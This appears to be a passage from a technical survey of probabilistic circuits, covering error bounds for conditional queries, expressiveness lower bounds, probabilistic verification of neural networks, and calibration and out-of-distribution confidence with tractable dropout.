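A total variation distance of 0.08 means that the circuit's probability for any single event is off by at most 0.08. But a conditional probability is a ratio of two such probabilities, and division can magnify a small error. Suppose a third warning light comes on in one machine in 1,000, and all those machines fail, but a circuit predicts that none of them will. The total variation distance can be as small as 0.001, even though the circuit puts the probability of failure given the third light at 0 when it is actually 1. Leland and Choi prove that, in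 general, a small total variation distance does not guarantee that conditional probabilities are close.

To see how much protection the distance gives, write TV for it and split the error by adding and subtracting Q(F, e) / P(e):

|P(F | e) − Q(F | e)| ≤ |P(F, e) − Q(F, e)| / P(e) + Q(F | e) × |Q(e) − P(e)| / P(e) ≤ 2TV / P(e)

With both lights lit, P(e) is 0.1 and the bound is 2 × 0.08 / 0.1 = 1.6, which is vacuous because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A more careful derivation removes the factor of 2. Let s = Q(F | e). The error times P(e) equals (1 − s) times the shortfall in the circuit's probability for F and e, plus s times the excess in its probability for e without F. Neither the shortfall nor the excess can be more than TV, and the weights add up to 1, so the error is at most TV / P(e).

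That gives a bound of 0.8 here, while the actual error is 0.2. Since the circuit's answer is 0.428, an error of up to 0.8 allows every probability from 0 to 1. For evidence ten times rarer, the bound is ten times as large.

KL divergence gives a more useful bound on the average error. By the chain rule, the divergence for the joint distribution is the sum of the divergence for the lights and the average divergence for failure given the lights:

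KL(joint) = KL(lights) + average over e of KL(F given e)

Neither term can be negative, so the average conditional divergence is at most the joint one. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation distance is at most √(KL / 2), with KL in natural logarithms. For a yes-or-no outcome such as failure, that distance is simply the difference between the two probabilities. Since an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average,

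average over e of |P(F | e) − Q(F | e)| ≤ √(KL(joint) / 2)

The average calibration error can't exceed the left-hand side. To measure calibration, we pool all the cases with the same forecast before comparing that forecast with their outcomes, and pooling can cancel errors but can't increase them.

In the two-warnings example, the joint divergence is 0.0363, so the bound is 0.135, while the actual calibration error is 0.08. The bound is informative, but it applies only to the average error. The error for machines with both lights lit is 0.2, well above the bound.

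*V-ECE* (2026) explains that the calibration error for any strictly proper score is how much the score would improve if each forecast were replaced with the actual frequency among the cases that received it. For the logarithmic score, *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) gives this quantity as an average KL divergence. Replacing the circuit's four forecasts with the true frequencies reduces the average penalty from 0.360 to 0.324. This reduction equals the entire joint divergence because the circuit's distribution of the lights is already correct.

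With many variables, the bound soon becomes uninformative. Suppose one large circuit covers 56 independent machines of this kind, or 168 variables. Divergences of independent parts add up, so the joint divergence is 56 × 0.0363 = 2.04 and the bound is just over 1. The overall fit then no longer guarantees anything about calibration, but this doesn't mean the circuit is miscalibrated. The calibration error for each machine is still only 0.08. To keep the bound at 0.05 with 1,000 variables, the joint divergence would have to be at most 0.005, an average of 0.000005 per variable.

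The joint divergence is also hard to measure. The average logarithmic score on test data estimates the divergence plus the entropy of the true distribution, and that entropy is usually unknown. We can therefore use the score to judge which of two circuits fits better, but not how far either is from the true distribution.

### What training rewards

Circuits usually learn by maximizing the joint log-likelihood, which splits in the same way as the divergence:

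log Q(e, F) = log Q(F | e) + log Q(e)

Someone who wants to predict failures cares only about log Q(F | e). In *Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt (1997) used this split to explain why Bayesian networks with few restrictions on their structure sometimes classified worse than naive Bayes, a very simple model that treats all the attributes as independent within each class. They argued that with many attributes, the log Q(e) term dominates the score, so a network can score well while making large errors about the class.

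For the two-warnings circuit, the average penalty is 1.46, of which 1.10 comes from the lights and 0.36 from failure given the lights. Correcting all four failure probabilities would reduce the total by only 2.5%. If the circuit also had to model 200 other sensors, each adding 0.5 to the penalty, the same correction would reduce the total by less than 0.04%. A circuit with a limited graph will then sacrifice accuracy about failures whenever that buys a slightly better fit to the sensors. (If the graph can represent the truth and the data are unlimited, there is no conflict, because the true joint distribution maximizes both terms.)

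The obvious remedy is to train directly on the conditional probability. In *Discriminative Learning of Sum-Product Networks* (2012), Gens and Domingos introduced the first algorithms for doing this with sum-product networks and got the best results at the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They say joint training on the same features had been "led astray by the large number of features", few of which helped to tell the classes apart.

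But this remedy loses much of what makes circuits attractive. The image network has no distribution over the features, so it can't average over a missing feature or predict a feature from the label.

Some methods combine joint and conditional training. *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks* (2018) trains on a weighted mix of the two losses and divides the joint loss by the number of variables so that it doesn't dominate the conditional one. For Bayesian networks, Grossman and Domingos (2004), in *Learning Bayesian Network Classifiers by Maximizing Conditional Likelihood*, chose the graph by conditional likelihood and then set the parameters by joint likelihood. On a large set of benchmarks, this gave better class probabilities than naive Bayes or networks trained only on the joint. So the mismatch between joint training and conditional prediction seems to affect the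 probabilities as well as the choice of label.

Conditional training doesn't guarantee calibration either. Guo and colleagues studied image classifiers that were overconfident even though they were trained with a conditional loss. *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification* proposes keeping the joint objective and recalibrating the circuit after training.

### How good a fit is good enough

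In principle, a better-fitting circuit would solve all these problems, but how close the fit must be depends on how rare the evidence is. Peharz asks only for a "sufficiently good approximation" of the true joint distribution. As the total variation distance between the circuit's distribution and the true one goes to zero, so does the error of every conditional whose evidence has positive probability.

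By the sharper bound, keeping a conditional within 0.05 of the truth is guaranteed if the distance is at most 0.05 × P(e). For the two-warnings graph, Aden-Ali and Ashtiani's formula counts 14 parameters (six inputs with two values each, plus two weights). Leaving out the constants and logarithms, and assuming that the graph can represent the truth, it gives the sample sizes in the third column:

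| Probability of the evidence | Distance needed | Samples to fit the joint that closely | Samples to check one conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 560,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 56 million | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 5.6 billion | 400,000 |

The last column assumes counting failures among about 400 machines with the evidence in question, which is enough to estimate one failure rate to within 0.05 with about 95% confidence. The numbers in the third column are much larger because a bound on total variation distance covers every event at once. A well-chosen circuit may do well with far less data, but this bound then doesn't guarantee its accuracy on rare evidence, so that accuracy should be tested.

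The requirement is weaker if only the average error on one query matters. An average conditional divergence of 0.005 keeps that error below 0.05, however badly the circuit models the other variables. But people also run unplanned queries on a circuit, and each has its own conditional divergence.

A circuit answers every conditional query accurately, however rare the evidence, if each of its marginal probabilities is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one, for some small ε. A conditional is a ratio of two marginals, so it is then within a factor of (1 + ε)² of its true value, and marginals within about 5% give conditionals within about 10%. Leland and Choi call this condition on the marginals relative approximation. They show that it implies a total variation distance of at most ε / 2, but that a small distance does not imply it. The two-warnings circuit is far from meeting this standard,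 since it gives a probability of 0.0252 to a failure with only B lit, almost five times the true 0.0052.

For yes-or-no variables, meeting the standard amounts to estimating the probability of every complete state to within the same factor. With 200 variables there are about 10⁶⁰ states, and almost none will ever appear in a dataset.

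## Results from complexity theory: what no small circuit can capture

Unlimited data would remove a circuit's learning error but not its representation error, which depends on the graph. A circuit with enough nodes can represent any distribution over yes-or-no variables, for example by giving each state its own product. With n variables, that can take 2ⁿ products, so complexity theorists study what small circuits can represent, where "small" means that the circuit's size is polynomial in n.

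### Easy marginals but no small circuit

A small circuit makes marginals easy to compute, so a distribution whose marginals are hard to compute can't have one. Some distributions with tractable marginals also have no small sum-product network. *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks* (Martens and Medabalimi, 2014) gives an example, which disproves Poon and Domingos's speculation that hard marginals were the only obstacle.

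In a set of m towns, each pair has a yes-or-no variable for whether a road joins them. A spanning tree is a set of roads that connects all the towns without forming a loop. The distribution gives every spanning tree the same probability and every other set of roads zero. With four towns there are 6 variables and 64 states, of which 16 are spanning trees.

A classical theorem shows that the number of these trees equals the determinant of a matrix. For four towns, the matrix is 3 × 3, with 3 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else, and its determinant is 16. A given road is in 8 of the 16 trees, so it is present with probability 0.5. Martens and Medabalimi's algorithm computes any marginal this way in time roughly proportional to n^1.19, where n is the number of variables.

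They prove that for m ≥ 20 towns, a smooth and decomposable circuit representing this distribution must have at least 2^(m/30240) nodes, however deep it is. The same bound applies to circuits that come arbitrarily close to the distribution, and it doesn't rely on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

The proof first breaks a circuit with s nodes into a sum of at most s² terms. Each term is a product of two factors that depend on separate groups of roads, each containing between a third and two-thirds of the total. Because the weights can't be negative, terms can't cancel, so if any term is positive for a set of roads with a loop, the circuit wrongly gives that set a positive probability.

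For some sets of three towns, the first factor depends on two of the connecting roads and the second factor on the third. If the first factor is positive for some state that includes its two roads, and the second is positive for some state that includes its road, combining these states gives a set of roads that contains a triangle and has positive probability, which is an error. So each term must be zero on either every tree with the first two roads or every tree with the third. At least m³/60 triangles are split this way, and together they leave each term positive on at most a fraction 2^(−m/15120) of the trees. Covering all the trees therefore takes at least 2^(m/15120) terms, and s is at least the square root of that number.

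The bound is exponential, but it grows very slowly at first. It passes 1,000 nodes only at about 300,000 towns, or 45 billion variables. Martens and Medabalimi expect a tighter analysis to improve the constant substantially. As it stands, the theorem shows that small circuits cannot capture some tractable distributions, but it doesn't rule out a modest circuit for any problem of ordinary size.

### Approximation can be hard too

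A slightly inaccurate circuit would be good enough for many purposes, but Leland and Choi proved that tolerating some error does not remove the difficulty in general. Given an arbitrary distribution, it is NP-hard to produce a model that has tractable marginals and is within a total variation distance of 1/4 of it. This applies to every kind of model with tractable marginals, including probabilistic circuits.

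Their proof uses satisfiability, the standard NP-hard problem. The input is a logical formula over yes-or-no variables X₁ to Xₙ, and the task is to decide whether any assignment of values makes it true. Leland and Choi add one more variable, Y, and define a distribution that is uniform over two groups of states:

- Y is true and the X variables satisfy the formula.
- Y is false and every X variable is true.

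The second group always has exactly one state. If M assignments satisfy the formula, the probability that Y is true is M / (M + 1). This probability is 0 for an unsatisfiable formula and at least 0.5 for a satisfiable one.

A model within 0.25 of this distribution gives Y a probability below 0.25 in the first case and above 0.25 in the second, so one marginal query is enough to determine whether the formula is satisfiable. A fast method for building such models would therefore solve satisfiability quickly. By Pinsker's inequality, building a model with a KL divergence below 0.125 is just as hard.

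If exactly one assignment satisfies the formula, the distribution has only two possible states, and a circuit with two products represents it perfectly. But writing down that circuit requires finding the satisfying assignment, which is the hard part. Leland and Choi also conclude that small circuits can't approximate every distribution unless P = NP. The reduction alone doesn't show this, because a small circuit may exist even when nobody can find it efficiently.

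Training data would make this particular problem easy. If the formula is satisfiable, Y is true in at least half of the samples on average, and each of those samples contains a solution. The theorem therefore limits compiling one model into another more directly than it limits learning from data. Compilation starts from a compact description, such as a Bayesian network, a program or the weights of a neural network, and the information we want may be hard to extract from it.

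### Rare events

Even a very close approximation can be badly wrong about rare events. To prove this, Leland and Choi take an event with a small probability δ, divide the probability of every state in it by a factor K, and scale up all the other states slightly to compensate. The total variation distance between the two distributions is less than δ, but the event's probability is too low by a factor of K.

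Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident in one of every 10,000 uses, but a circuit puts the chance at one in 10 million. Over 10 million uses, the circuit predicts one accident, when there would be about 1,000. If the circuit's other probabilities are correct except for the slight rescaling needed to make them sum to one, the total variation distance is just under 0.0001 and the KL divergence is about 0.0006. The mistake therefore hardly affects average log-likelihood, which is only 0.0006 per case below the best possible value.

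### The cost of determinism

Finding the most probable state and computing entropy are tractable for deterministic circuits, but determinism can make a circuit exponentially larger. Leland and Choi show this increase with a distribution over n × n grids of zeros and ones. A row or column is special if its sum is divisible by 3. The distribution mixes grids that have an odd number of special rows with grids that have an odd number of special columns.

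The row half needs only a small circuit. It processes the grid row by row, tracking the current row's remainder (three possibilities) and whether the number of special rows so far is odd or even (two). That makes six combinations per cell, so the size grows in proportion to n². The column half works the same way, and one sum node joins the two. The combined circuit is not deterministic, because any grid that satisfies both conditions makes both inputs to the sum node non-zero, and some grids do.

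Leland and Choi prove that any decomposable and deterministic circuit that approximates this distribution to within a total variation distance of roughly 1/16 has size exponential in n. This result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP either. It limits the use of circuits for finding most probable states, but marginal and conditional queries don't need determinism.

### Natural data and larger families of circuits

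Researchers built the distributions in these theorems from graph theory, logic and arithmetic specifically to be hard for circuits, so the theorems don't show that circuits fail on photographs or patient records. Martens and Medabalimi ask whether most "natural" distributions have a fundamentally different character. They also say that distributions with intractable marginals are unlikely to be learnable by any model, so it is debatable whether failing to represent them is a serious drawback.

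Their proof suggests that negative weights could make circuits more expressive. It relies on terms being unable to cancel, whereas the determinant that counts spanning trees uses subtraction. A circuit with negative weights can subtract one distribution from another, so it can represent a ring-shaped density as a wide bell curve minus a narrow one. An ordinary mixture would need many small bell curves arranged in a circle.

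Subtraction can produce negative probabilities. Squared circuits avoid this by allowing negative weights and squaring the output. Making the probabilities add up to 1 requires multiplying the circuit by itself, which is tractable if the circuit is structured-decomposable but takes time quadratic in its size.

Probabilistic generating circuits are a related family that encodes a distribution as a polynomial. *Probabilistic Generating Circuits* (2024) explains that they are equivalent to probabilistic circuits with negative weights when the variables are yes-or-no. But computing their marginals becomes hard if variables can take four or more values.

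Even these extensions don't cover every tractable distribution. Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization*, describe simple functions that have fast algorithms for marginals but no efficient representation in any known circuit model. Their proof assumes that FP ≠ #P, which follows from P ≠ NP. They also show that a small circuit does exist whenever a fast algorithm can handle "virtual evidence", which reweights a variable's values instead of fixing one of them.

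### Why probabilities about neural networks are hard to compute

We need a distribution over a neural network's inputs to say how likely the network is to behave in a certain way. That probability is the total probability of the inputs that lead to the behaviour.

A tiny network shows the difficulty. Its inputs A, B and C are fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. One neuron outputs 1 if A + B is at least 1, and another outputs 1 if C − B is at least 0. The final neuron outputs 1 if both of the others do, so the network computes the formula "(A or B) and (C or not B)". Four of the eight possible inputs satisfy it, so the network outputs 1 with probability 0.5.

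The same construction turns any formula made of such clauses into a network, with one neuron per clause. If the inputs are n fair coin flips, the probability that the network outputs 1 is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. Counting those assignments is #P-hard, so computing the probability is also #P-hard. Even deciding whether the probability is above zero is NP-hard.

A rough answer is much easier to get, since running the network on a few hundred random inputs usually estimates the probability to within 0.05. But if only one input in 2¹⁰⁰ triggers the behaviour, random inputs will almost certainly miss it.

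*On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (Khosravi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof that, even for a predictor as simple as logistic regression, computing the average output is NP-hard when the inputs follow a naive Bayes distribution.

### Predictors that are already circuits

Khosravi and colleagues found an exception for regression, where the model predicts a number. Their predictor is a deterministic circuit with numbers attached to its edges. Each input activates some of the edges, and the prediction is the sum of their numbers. The mean, variance and higher moments of the prediction are tractable if this circuit and the circuit for the input distribution share a tree of variables, as with other averages of one circuit over another.

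The researchers hid some of the features in four regression datasets and averaged the predictions over the missing values. Averaging gave more accurate predictions than filling in the mean, the median, the circuit's most probable values or values from a standard statistical imputation method.

Classification is harder because a classifier usually passes its score through a sigmoid function to get a probability. Khosravi and colleagues prove that averaging this probability is NP-hard even when the circuits share a tree, so they approximate the average from the moments of the score. Their simplest approximation worked well for classifying images with missing pixels, but accuracy depends only on choosing the right label, and the probabilities can still be far off. For example, if a score is equally likely to be 0 or 6, applying the sigmoid to the average score of 3 gives 0.95, but the average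 of the two probabilities is 0.75.

Khosravi and colleagues also used their method to study a model of US health insurance costs. The model's average prediction was $31,355 for smokers and $8,741 for non-smokers, while the averages for women and men differed by only $974. For female smokers with one child, the average was $30,974 in the southeast and $27,250 in the southwest. The dataset contained only four such women in the southeast and three in the southwest. Khosravi and colleagues present this as a case where circuits are useful, because there are too few examples for a direct estimate. The averages are exact for the learned distribution, but that distribution is based on very little data for such small groups.

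### Compiling a network into a circuit

Another approach is to convert an existing network into a circuit without changing what it computes. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, did this for networks in which all inputs and neuron outputs are 0 or 1. Such a network is a logical function, even though its weights can be any real numbers. One of their examples is a neuron that outputs 1 when

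1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

If C is 0, this means "A or B", and if C is 1, it means "A and B". Shi and colleagues compile each neuron into a small logical circuit, connect the circuits the way the neurons are connected, and convert the result into a decomposable and deterministic circuit. Compiling a neuron and converting the connected circuit can each cause an exponential blow-up. Compiling even a single neuron is NP-hard in general, but manageable if the weights are whole numbers that are not too large. When they compiled single neurons with 256 inputs, two digits of precision in the weights were enough for 98.6% accuracy, but at five digits every attempt ran out of memory.

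Their largest reported circuit was compiled from a small neural network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in 16 × 16-pixel black-and-white images. The network had two convolutional layers and one output neuron, and was 98.74% accurate. The circuit had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges, and it gave exact answers about all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. For one picture of a zero, the circuit showed that three white pixels were enough to make the network classify the image as a zero, whatever the other 253 pixels were.

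Shi and colleagues also compared two networks trained to tell ones from twos, with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. Over all possible images, an average of 11.77 pixels had to change to alter the first network's answer, and 3.62 to alter the second's. Over the test images, the averages were only 4.47 and 2.61. Almost all possible images look like static, so the averages over all images are a poor measure of how easily an error in a real digit would mislead either network.

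Other researchers have extended this approach. In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) compile networks with one-bit weights into decision diagrams to measure their robustness. *Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality* (2020) uses approximate counting on 1,056 network-verification formulas that the exact compilers c2d and D4 could not handle, each with around 100,000 variables.

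### Exact and bounded verification

Probabilistic verification computes the chance that a network satisfies one chosen property, without building a circuit that can answer other questions. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024) do this exactly for ReLU networks in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*. Each neuron in a ReLU network outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is linear within each of many flat-sided regions of its input space. Weighted model integration finds the regions, or parts of them, where the property holds and adds up their probabilities. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and computing the volume of even one region is hard in high dimensions.

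Morettin and colleagues first studied an income classifier with three inputs and two hidden layers of eight neurons. It was about 90% accurate, but they calculated that in one version, raising the hourly wage could lower the predicted income class across about 20% of the input space.

They then verified a network with three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. For each of 100 test points, they checked whether a random nearby input had more than a 10% chance of changing the prediction. This took an average of 0.35 seconds per point for the smallest neighbourhoods. When the neighbourhoods were 20 times as wide, the points that failed the test took about 46 minutes each, even with the faster of their two search orders.

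Morettin and colleagues used the same method to compare the larger network with a surrogate, a random forest of eight trees meant to imitate it. For 78 of the 100 test points, the two models agreed on every nearby input. For another 10, the probability that they disagreed on a nearby input was below 0.1, and for the remaining 12 it was higher.

Recent work gives up exact answers to handle larger networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the inputs follow a bell-curve distribution and divides the input space into boxes. A separate verifier proves that some boxes are entirely safe and others entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability that the network behaves safely, and 1 minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The algorithm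 keeps splitting the undecided boxes to bring the two bounds closer together. *BaB-prob* (2025) also divides the problem into cases, but splits on the inputs to individual neurons.

Li and colleagues tested their method on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They showed that one network satisfies a safety rule with probability between 0.985 and 1. On networks for landing a rocket, which are smaller but have nine inputs instead of five, the bounds were often much wider.

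| Work | Network | Inputs | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Two convolutional layers, one output neuron | 256 binary pixels | Exact, for many queries |
| Morettin and colleagues | Three hidden layers of 32 neurons | 3 | Exact, one property at a time |
| Li and colleagues, aircraft | Six layers of 50 neurons | 5 | Bounds 0.015 to 0.076 apart |
| Li and colleagues, rocket | Five hidden layers of 20 neurons | 9 | Bounds 0.08 to 0.65 apart |

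Large language models have billions of weights and take thousands of words as input. Li and colleagues say that the computation their method needs in the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so faster computers alone won't make it practical for models of this size.

### When a circuit's guarantee applies to a network

If a network is too large to compile, we can still use a surrogate, provided that we can bound the difference between the two. Let N be the network, S the surrogate, p the distribution of real inputs and q the circuit's distribution of inputs. For any behaviour E, adding and subtracting the probability that S shows E on real inputs gives

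|P_p(N shows E) − P_q(S shows E)| ≤ P_p(N and S differ) + TV(p, q)

The first term on the right is how often the surrogate gets the network's output wrong, and the second is the total variation distance between the two input distributions. (For a chatbot or another network with random outputs, the first term becomes the average total variation distance between the two models' output distributions.)

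Suppose a surrogate differs from a chatbot by 0.02 on average, and the input distributions are 0.03 apart. If the surrogate gives a refusal probability of exactly 0.2, the chatbot's true refusal rate is between 0.15 and 0.25. But if the surrogate gives a probability of 0.001 for a dangerous answer, the true rate is between 0 and 0.051.

Compiling the network makes the first term zero and leaves the second unchanged. Shi and colleagues' circuits match their networks exactly, but the uniform distribution over all images is almost as far as possible from the distribution of handwritten digits.

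We can estimate the first term by running both models on the same real inputs. The second is difficult to compute even when both input distributions are circuits. *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (2026) points out that circuits inherit the hardness of computing this distance for simpler models. For a deployed system, we don't have a circuit or a formula for p, only a sample of the inputs people have sent so far.

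## Classification experiments: how confident circuits are on familiar and unfamiliar data

The theorems don't establish how circuits trained on ordinary data behave, and much of the experimental evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Random Sum-Product Networks*, Peharz, Vergari and colleagues (2019) reported that their circuits "yield well-calibrated uncertainties" and can detect anomalies. In *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) found that circuits of the same type confidently labelled photographs of scenes and objects as digits. Kristian Kersting co-wrote both papers. Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies measured different things.

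### What the early experiments measured

The circuits in the 2019 study have random graphs. An algorithm splits the variables at random into two halves, splits each half again, and repeats the whole process several times. The researchers then add sums and products to match the splits and train the weights much as they would train a neural network. A classifier of this type has one top sum node for each class. The node for class y computes S(x | y), the density of image x among images of that class, and Bayes' rule turns these densities into label probabilities:

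P(y | x) = S(x | y) × P(y) / S(x)

P(y) is the overall frequency of class y. S(x), the input density, is the sum of S(x | y) × P(y) over all classes, so it measures how typical the image is, whatever its label.

The main experiments examined the input density, S(x). Peharz and colleagues trained a circuit to classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, then trained it further with weight λ = 0.2 on the classification loss and 0.8 on a loss for fitting the images. They computed the input density of MNIST test digits and of two unfamiliar sets, SEMEION (another collection of handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Every SEMEION digit had a lower density than every MNIST digit, and the SVHN and MNIST values overlapped by less than 1%. The closest equivalent calculation on a neural network gave heavily overlapping values.

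They also trained circuits to fit images without labels. Several other deep generative models had failed a similar test by giving unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones. A circuit trained on pictures of clothing gave clearly lower likelihoods to MNIST digits. One trained on CIFAR-10 mostly gave lower likelihoods to SVHN images, though the two sets of likelihoods overlapped somewhat more. *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2022) later repeated this finding when it introduced circuits of this type.

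These results are good for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they are not evidence of calibration. Detection only requires that unfamiliar images score lower than familiar ones. Squaring every density would change the probabilities but not the order, so the detector would work just as well. The study doesn't report a calibration error for the label probabilities.

The 2018 preprint *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks* comes closest to measuring calibration. It reports the average logarithmic score on test data, which reflects both calibration and sharpness, and lower is better. The circuits scored 0.085 on MNIST, against 0.087 for a neural network. They scored 0.353 against 0.297 on clothing pictures, and 1.695 against 1.618 on newsgroup posts. Their label probabilities were therefore about as good as the network's on the easiest dataset and slightly worse on the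 other two.

In another experiment from the preprint, the researchers deleted random pixels from MNIST digits and had the circuits average over the missing values exactly. The circuit with λ = 0.2 did far better than a neural network once more than 60% of the pixels were missing. A circuit trained only to classify (λ = 1) was roughly on par with the network. Its averaging was just as exact, but it had not learned a reasonable distribution of pixels to average over.

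### How an improbable input gets a near-certain label

Suppose a circuit labels machines as healthy or faulty from a single vibration reading. The two classes are equally common. Healthy readings follow a bell curve centred at 0 and faulty readings follow one centred at 1, both with standard deviation 1.

| Reading | Density if healthy | Density if faulty | Probability of faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
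| 0.5 | 0.352 | 0.352 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.242 | 0.818 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.99993 |

A reading of 10 is very improbable under both classes, but about 13,000 times more probable under the second than the first. Bayes' rule uses only that ratio, so the circuit is almost certain that the reading belongs to the second class. In this example, the further a reading is from the training data, the more confident the circuit becomes.

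The effect is much stronger with images, because the densities multiply over thousands of values. An SVHN image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If one class assigns a 1% higher density than another to each value in a photograph of a sofa, the ratio between their densities for the whole image is 1.01³⁰⁷², or about 19 trillion to one.

The label probability is still exact for the circuit's distribution, but a real reading of 10 probably comes from something the circuit has no class for, such as a broken sensor. The input density would reveal this, since it is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ at a reading of 10 and 0.35 at 0.5. Bayes' rule divides by the input density, so the label probabilities don't include that information.

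### The test on unfamiliar photographs

By 2023, many researchers assumed that circuits were not overconfident in the way neural networks are. In talk slides on their study, Ventola and colleagues list the random-circuit paper and the 2020 tutorial by Choi and colleagues among the works that presented circuits as well-calibrated.

A random circuit with 1.83 million parameters was trained to classify the house-number digits in SVHN, then tested on three unrelated sets of photographs, CIFAR-100, CINIC and LSUN. Any digit label is wrong for these images, so the classifier should be very uncertain about them.

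As their measure of doubt, Ventola and colleagues used the entropy of the label probabilities:

H = −Σ P(y | x) × log P(y | x)

With natural logarithms and ten digits, the entropy is 2.30 if every digit is equally likely. It falls to 0.08 if one digit has probability 0.99 and the others share the rest. The researchers flagged an image as unfamiliar if its entropy was above a threshold. With a threshold that left 95% of the SVHN images unflagged, they flagged only 24% of the LSUN images. The circuit labeled the other 76% as digits about as confidently as it labeled ordinary house numbers.

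Lowering the entropy threshold rejects more of the LSUN photographs but also more of the house numbers. The gap between the two rejection rates was widest at a threshold of 0.05, where the circuit rejected 28.7% of the house numbers and still failed to reject 21.8% of the LSUN photographs.

This refutes the idea that exact inference protects a classifier from overconfidence, but it doesn't contradict the earlier density results. The first study looked at S(x) and this one at P(y | x), and the training may have differed too. Ventola and colleagues ran all their experiments with λ = 1, which in the earlier paper's definition means training only to classify. (Their supplementary material describes the setting as maximizing each image's likelihood under its own class, which would be a different objective, so there is some doubt about what they did.)

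Classification training doesn't teach a circuit the input density. If we multiply all ten class densities of an image by the same number, the label probabilities and the loss don't change. *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks* warns that at λ = 1 we can't expect the circuit's distribution of inputs to match the data. Monitoring S(x) in a circuit trained with λ = 0.2 might have flagged many more of the photographs, but the 2023 paper doesn't include that comparison.

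### Tractable dropout inference

Ventola and colleagues attribute the failure to missing epistemic uncertainty, since a circuit with fixed weights cannot represent uncertainty about those weights. Their remedy adapts Monte Carlo dropout, a method from neural networks. Dropout began as a training technique that randomly deletes parts of a network to prevent overfitting. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed keeping it on during prediction. The network processes each input many times with different random deletions, and the spread of its outputs gives an estimate of uncertainty about the weights.

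In a circuit, the deletions happen at the sum nodes. Each input to a sum node is deleted with probability p and survives with probability q = 1 − p, so the node's value becomes random:

S = Σᵢ δᵢ wᵢ Nᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of input i, Nᵢ is its value, and δᵢ is 1 if it survives and 0 if not. A circuit could process an image 100 times and average the results, as a neural network does. But sums and products are simple enough that we can calculate the mean and variance directly. The deletions at a node are independent of everything below it, so the mean is

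E[S] = q Σᵢ wᵢ E[Nᵢ]

For the variance, we start with one term. Since δ is always 0 or 1, δ² = δ, and the average of (δN)² is q × E[N²]. This gives

Var[δN] = q (Var[N] + E[N]²) − q² E[N]² = q (Var[N] + p E[N]²)

Adding up the terms gives the variance of the whole node:

Var[S] = q Σᵢ wᵢ² (Var[Nᵢ] + p E[Nᵢ]²) + q² Σ_{i≠j} wᵢ wⱼ Cov[Nᵢ, Nⱼ]

Product nodes are easier. Because the circuit is decomposable, a product's inputs share no nodes further down, so their deletions are independent:

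E[P] = Πᵢ E[Nᵢ]

Var[P] = Πᵢ (Var[Nᵢ] + E[Nᵢ]²) − Πᵢ E[Nᵢ]²

The nodes at the bottom of the circuit have no deletions, so each starts with its usual value as the mean and a variance of zero. A user can set a higher variance to express doubt about a particular input. One pass up the circuit then produces a mean and a variance for every class.

For example, when both lights are lit in the two-warnings circuit, its two components contribute 0.016 and 0.084 to the total of 0.1. With p = 0.1, the mean is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.016² + 0.084²) = 0.00066, so the standard deviation is 0.026. Random deletions would give the same numbers after enough repetitions.

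### Where the calculation stops being exact

The covariance terms are the first difficulty. If two inputs of a sum node share a node further down, a deletion there affects both. Tree-shaped circuits have no shared nodes, so the covariances are zero. Ventola and colleagues also derive a formula for the balanced random circuits they use. There is no general closed formula for an arbitrary graph, so they suggest either bounding each covariance by the product of the two standard deviations or ignoring it. Ignoring it amounts to treating the shared node as two separate copies.

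A bigger problem is that label probabilities are ratios. In the two-warnings circuit, the probability of failure with both lights lit depends on which components survive:

| Surviving components | Chance | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | 0.428 |
| First only | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Second only | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0 / 0, undefined |

The ratio is undefined in the last row, so it has no well-defined mean or variance. The researchers instead use a Taylor approximation, which replaces the ratio with a simpler function that is accurate near the average values. Without the last row, the true standard deviation here is 0.113, but their formula gives 0.029, about a quarter of that, even with the correct covariances. The formula may be more accurate in their own circuits, where sum nodes have hundreds of inputs and losing one usually matters less.

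In a balanced circuit, the deletions shrink the mean of every class by the same factor, and Bayes' rule cancels that factor. So if the weights are fixed, any change in a label's probability comes from the correction terms in the Taylor approximation.

Someone also has to choose p. Ventola and colleagues used 0.1 for SVHN and 0.2 for MNIST, which they describe as enough to give useful uncertainty without losing accuracy. The choice matters because raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 in the two-warnings circuit increases the standard deviation from 29% to 43% of the mean.

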